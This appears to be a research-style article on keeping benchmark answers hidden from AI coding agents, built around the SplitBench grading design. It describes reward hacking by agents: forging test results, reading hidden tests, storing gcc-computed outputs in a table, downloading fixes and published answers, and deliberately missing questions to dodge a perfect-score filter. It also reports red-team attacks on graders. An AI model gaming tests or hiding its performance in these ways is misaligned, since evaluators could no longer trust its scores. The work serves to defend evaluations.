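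Late copying is safer for these criteria than for ordinary tests. In sudo L7, a language model reads the transcript, runs the code and compares the work with written criteria. A program that found an ordinary test's expected value during grading could just return it, but a program that found these criteria could not go back and do the investigation that the agent had skipped.

Tests that arrive late can also help an agent's code tamper with the results. After the repairs to SWE-bench Verified, BenchJack's new exploit read the tests inside the grading container to identify which results to forge. It passed 400 of the 500 tasks.

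A third option is to grade in a separate container, as Harbor allows. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Amazon, which creates containers for training coding agents. The trainer extracts the agent's changes, applies them in a new container made from the same image, restores the official tests and runs them. It leaves out changes to test settings files because an earlier agent had used one to bypass the tests. But the tests' expected values are still in the container where the agent's code runs.

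Houlamy and colleagues cite a study in which Zeng and colleagues graded Terminal-Bench tasks in a separate, clean container and repeatedly strengthened the grader. The strongest attacker that could read the grader's code still succeeded in 63% of its attempts. The figure covers every kind of attack, so it doesn't show how many used an expected value.

In October 2026, Harbor's developers proposed a tool called the Rewardkit Worker, which adds file permissions to the grading container. The agent's code runs there under a restricted account that cannot open the expected answers. According to Houlamy and colleagues, Terminal-Bench has begun to adopt the tool. It protects the answers only if task authors choose to use it and if the container's settings and the kernel, the core of the operating system, are secure.

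| Where the answers are during grading | What the agent's code can read | What protects the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's container, behind file permissions | Files its account may open | Limits on the account |
| Agent's container, copied in after it stops | Tests and expected values | The agent's code was written before they arrived |
| Separate grading container | Tests and expected values | The agent's code was written without access to them |
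| Separate container, behind file permissions | Files its account may open | Limits on the account, and the kernel |
| Outside every container that runs the agent's code | Test inputs | The isolation of the container |

Moving the answers outside does not help if the grader sends them back to the model. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 147 environments and found that 60 had returned some form of the reference answer to it. Most of these leaks were in feedback, error messages or extra data attached to a tool's result. One coding environment listed every hidden test by name after each failed submission. These leaks turned up in the environments and records of an ordinary training run, without a deliberate attack.

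### How SplitBench grades a submission

SplitBench keeps the expected values outside every environment that runs the agent's work, and it sends the agent no feedback from grading. Houlamy and colleagues explain it with the DeepSWE task mentioned at the start, in which a small scripting language called ABS must return "ace" for the expression `"abcdef"[::2]`. SplitBench grades the task as follows:

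1. The agent edits the source code of the ABS interpreter, the program that runs ABS code. It can try any expression it likes.
2. When the agent stops, SplitBench collects the files it has changed in the interpreter's folder, leaving out test files. Anything the agent changed elsewhere stays behind.
3. SplitBench copies the collected files into a fresh copy of the original environment and builds the interpreter.
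4. A trusted component called the Oracle sends test inputs such as `"abcdef"[::2]`, without the expected results.
5. A small program called the adapter gives each input to the interpreter and returns whatever comes out.
6. SplitBench checks that the returned data has the right format and is not too large.
7. The Oracle compares each value with the expected one and decides whether the submission passes.

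The agent's code could take over the environment in step 5, replace the adapter and report that every test passed. Such a report would have no effect on the Oracle, which checks only the values.

The ABS task has 12 tests with 109 inputs, which SplitBench divides into four groups. Each group runs in its own environment without network access, and SplitBench deletes the environment afterwards. The agent's code therefore can't pass anything from one group to the next or send the inputs out.

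The evaluator can publish all the grading code, because the expected values are in separate data files. Only those files and the seed for any random test inputs have to stay secret. Epoch AI's MirrorCode also compares outputs outside the containers that run the agent's code, but it covers only one type of task, while SplitBench can grade existing benchmarks with their original tests.

If a task's result is a finished file, SplitBench skips the steps that run code. In one Terminal-Bench task, for example, the agent studies a picture of a chessboard and writes the winning moves to a file, and the Oracle compares them with the correct ones.

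### Results of converting and attacking the tasks

Houlamy and colleagues converted 180 of 202 tasks, including 68 of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 112 of the 113 in DeepSWE. One Claude agent rewrote the grading for each task, and another looked for ways to break it. The median conversion took just under two hours and would have cost about $10 at public prices.

To check that the new graders agreed with the old ones, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol attempt the tasks, then scored the same files with both graders. The verdicts matched in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons (98.7%). In 12 of the 18 disagreements, the agent had changed the test files or added tests that did not work. In five, the original grader had passed a submission even though its tests had crashed. The remaining submission gave different results from one run to the next.

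These comparisons leave out seven submissions that SplitBench wrongly rejected without grading because they contained a type of file link that the conversion didn't accept. Even if all seven counted as disagreements, the agreement rate would still be 98.2%. The comparisons also leave out five tasks whose original tests depend on something that a copy of the files doesn't preserve, such as a running server.

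The researchers then told Claude Opus 5.5 to get a passing verdict on each task without solving it. It had two attempts per task, one with a description of SplitBench's design and one with both the description and the task's grading code, but not the expected values. The model's own safeguards stopped 53 of the 360 attempts. SplitBench rejected 84% of the completed attempts in which the model had only the description, and 75% (126 of 168) of those in which it also had the grading code.

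| Why an attempt passed without solving the task | Limited knowledge | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Weak tests in the original task | 14 | 33 |
| Answers already public | 7 | 5 |
| Faked implementation | 0 | 3 |
| Mistake in the conversion | 1 | 1 |
| Flaw in SplitBench itself | 0 | 0 |

One of the conversion mistakes leaked the answer to the chess task. A comment in the Oracle's code gave the correct move. The reviewing agent missed the comment, and the attacker read it. The design is meant to keep answers out of the code, but an author can still write one in by accident.

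The faked implementations produced the right values without the code the task asked for. One task was to add a set of statistical functions to a software library. The attacker's submission passed each calculation to another library that already had those functions. The Oracle accepted the results because the values were correct.

The attack exposed no flaw in SplitBench, which is encouraging, but it used only one model, with one attempt per task at each level of knowledge. The instructions also prohibited the model from escaping the container or attacking the components that control network access. The result therefore supports the grading design more than the security of the containers and network controls it depends on.

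During conversion, the agents wrote 429 attacks. The original graders accepted 230 of them, which shows how easily submissions could fool those graders. SplitBench accepted none, but that result is less informative because the researchers admitted a conversion to the study only if it rejected all of its attacks.

SplitBench also makes an exception to its rule against trusting test reports: in 87 of the DeepSWE conversions, it accepts the reported results of tests for features the agent was not asked to change. There can be thousands of these tests, and rewriting each one would take a lot of work. A submission could forge their results, but it would still need the right values for the new feature.

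### Costs and limits

Fourteen of the 22 tasks that Houlamy and colleagues could not convert were incompatible with SplitBench's design. Five need special privileges or changes to system folders, three require a running process such as a server, and two put their results outside the folders SplitBench can collect. The other four set a speed target. The agent's code controls the environment it runs in, so speed measurements taken there are unreliable. The same problem rules out tasks like the one in which o3 took the answer from the call stack. SplitBench would have kept the correct tensor out of o3's reach, but the evaluator would still have needed a reliable way to time the kernel.

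Agents took about as long to attempt tasks under SplitBench as in the original environments, with a median for Sonnet of 157 seconds instead of 152. But network restrictions can change test results, because some tests need a connection. Yan and colleagues graded the 500 reference fixes from SWE-bench Verified under several conditions, and 11 received a different verdict when outgoing traffic was blocked. An evaluator can catch this as Yan and colleagues now do, by checking before any agent starts that the reference fix passes and an empty submission fails.

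Tasks that need the web are harder to protect. SplitBench can limit an agent to certain sites, but it can't control what the agent reads there, and it can't grade tasks that need network access during the tests. Zarov and colleagues removed later commits from the repositories in OpenSWE, a set of coding tasks, but agents in 24 of 66 sessions still downloaded the repository or the fix from GitHub. Those sessions averaged 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others. Many environments needed the network to copy repositories and install software, so the researchers wrote rules for individual sites, addresses and types of request. These rules tighten after setup, before the agent runs its first command.

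Keeping an answer secret doesn't help if the agent can guess it. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent must count the tokens, or units of text, in a dataset and write the number in a file. The test checks only that the correct number appears somewhere in the file, so an attacker passed by writing every number below ten million. SplitBench keeps each benchmark's original tests, and Houlamy and colleagues found that the tests for at least 34 of the 180 tasks accepted work that didn't solve them. An evaluator can fix these tests, but the new scores won't be comparable with the old ones.

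An agent may also be able to calculate the expected outputs with another program. In one of Zarov and colleagues' environments, agents had to write a compiler, which turns source code into a program that a computer can run. The sandbox contained the test programs and gcc, a standard compiler that the agents needed for the last stages of compilation. One agent used gcc to obtain the correct output for every test program and stored the outputs in a table inside its own compiler.

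The environment already renamed variables and changed the spacing in the test programs to catch such tables. Neither change affected the agent's table, which gave the right output for all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best legitimate compiler scored 289. When the researchers also rewrote numbers and added redundant brackets, the table failed on 98.6% of the programs. They think the only complete fix is to use new test programs for every build. Keeping the expected outputs on another machine did not protect them, because the agent had the inputs and a tool that could compute the outputs.

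No sandbox can protect answers that are already public. The tests for both of SplitBench's source benchmarks are online, and GAIA's answers were too at the time of the April audit. According to the newsletter article, the attacking agent downloaded the published answers and deliberately got a few questions wrong, because the leaderboard rejects perfect scores.

An evaluator can avoid this by writing new tasks and keeping them private. Heiner and colleagues took 38 of their 60 tasks from companies' private code, and they don't publish the real grading criteria. Outside researchers have to request the tasks before they can check whether any leak an answer or accept a wrong one.
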